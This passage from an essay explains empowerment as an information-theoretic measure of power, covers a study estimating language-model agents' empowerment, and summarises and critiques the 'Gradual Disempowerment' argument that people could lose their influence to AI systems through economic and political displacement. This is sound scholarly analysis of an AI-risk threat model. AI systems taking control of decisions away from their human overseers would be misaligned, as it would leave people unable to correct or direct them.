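Here *A* is the agent's action, *S* is the state that follows, and *I* is the number of bits each gives about the other. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. Suppose a robot can go through any of four doors, each leading to a different room. Someone who finds the robot in a room can tell which door it chose, so its empowerment is 2 bits, enough to distinguish four possibilities. If all the doors led to the same room, its empowerment would be zero. Empowerment is also lower when actions are unreliable. A button that always turns on a light gives 1 bit, but one that works half the time gives about 0.32.

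Empowerment measures ability without counting resources, but it ignores how much the outcomes matter. Someone who can choose among 1,024 wallpapers for a phone has 10 bits of empowerment, while a judge who can only convict or acquit has 1. Lukes's complaint that we can't compare powers without value judgements therefore applies to empowerment too.

In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025), Jinyeop Song and colleagues tried to estimate empowerment from recordings of language-model agents playing language games and browsing websites. Their estimates rose with the agents' average success at the tasks. However, they estimated what they call effective empowerment, which depends on how the agent actually chooses rather than on the best way it could choose. A robot that always goes through the first door has an effective empowerment of zero, even though it could open the other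 three. Someone who concluded from that zero that the robot lacks power would be committing the exercise fallacy.

### Richer people with less influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence over the world even if the economy boomed and no AI system ever tried to take over. The argument requires that the resources people rely on now would stop working for them, but not that an AI system could overcome human resistance.

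They start by observing that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the American economy, and they have money to spend mainly because about 60% of national income goes to labour. Governments need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives rulers a reason to keep them educated and reasonably content. If AI systems did this work better and more cheaply, companies that kept human staff would lose to those that didn't, and governments would face similar pressure from rival states.

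Wages would be a misleading guide to how far AI had taken over people's work. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. A worker might be earning more than ever a few years before her labor was no longer needed. She would then lose her bargaining power as well as her income, because a strike works only if the employer can't easily replace the strikers.

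Votes could stay the same, in which case a parliament's Banzhaf index would be identical before and after the change. But an election would decide less if ministers relied on AI systems even to tell them what the law was. A government that broke its promises would also have less to fear. Protesters now count on some police officers refusing to fire on them, and tax collectors count on most people paying without a fight. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to *rentier states*, which live on oil revenue and can give their citizens less attention.

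Even property, which seems to be the best protection for people, may not preserve their power. Someone who owns shares in AI companies gets richer as the companies grow, but Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might keep a great deal of wealth while their share of the economy shrinks, which they call *relative disempowerment*. Whether this is a loss of power depends on what people want to buy. Suppose people receive 60 of an economy's 100 units of income, and AI-run companies receive the other 40. If people and companies spend the same fraction of their income on land, and there are 100 plots, people get 60 of them. If the economy then grows to 1,000 units and people receive 100, they are two thirds richer but get only 10 plots. They can buy more of the goods whose supply grows with the economy, but less of those whose supply is fixed. In the extreme case, which Kulveit and colleagues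 call *absolute disempowerment*, the scarce goods include the land and energy that people need to stay alive.

Property also depends on courts and police, so it offers little protection against a government that no longer needs its citizens. And owning the right things at the start may not be enough. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who lost power to industrial entrepreneurs although they began with most of the wealth.

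Kulveit and colleagues also say that humanity would lose enormously even if its relative disempowerment were comfortable, because it could no longer direct economic resources to its chosen ends. This seems too strong to me. In the land example, people never had the other 900 units, so they haven't lost the ability to direct them. If AI companies spent those units on something people didn't need, such as computers in a desert, people could still do everything they could do before, and more. A shrinking share reduces people's power only where they compete with AI systems for the same things or where money buys influence over decisions that bind everyone. The second condition probably holds, since companies already lobby governments, but it needs more evidence than any other part of the argument.

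Earlier machines created new jobs as they destroyed old ones, so some people doubt that human labour will ever become unnecessary. Kulveit and colleagues reply that those machines took over narrow tasks and left people the more complex ones, whereas AI could come to do nearly all cognitive work. METR's evidence suggests that this has not happened yet, but also that it would be unwise to assume it will take long.

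Another objection is that institutions check one another, so a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues answer that this would protect people from the market by making them dependent on the state. Citizens would lose the influence they have as taxpayers, and the government would gain influence over them as the source of their income. This is a real drawback but not a decisive one, since pensioners in many democracies live on state payments and are among the voters whom politicians least like to offend. But pensioners live among workers who pay taxes and expect to retire one day, so we may not be able to infer much from their case about a country where nobody works.

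One might also argue that power would move from most people to a few, since the owners of AI companies would still be human. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that even owners would keep control, because AI systems would work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise. But supervision is only one kind of control. Chin and colleagues point out that someone can lose control at one level and keep it at a higher one. A shareholder who understands none of her company's decisions may still be able to sell or close the company, but she could not easily keep it competitive while insisting on understanding those decisions.

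Kulveit and colleagues want governments to track the loss of human influence as it happens, and suggest measuring labour's share of income and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. The first measures resources and the second measures the use of power, but neither would show whether a board follows an AI system's advice because the advice is good or because the board can no longer reject it. To find out, the board would have to occasionally reject the advice on something important and see whether the company carried out the board's decision.
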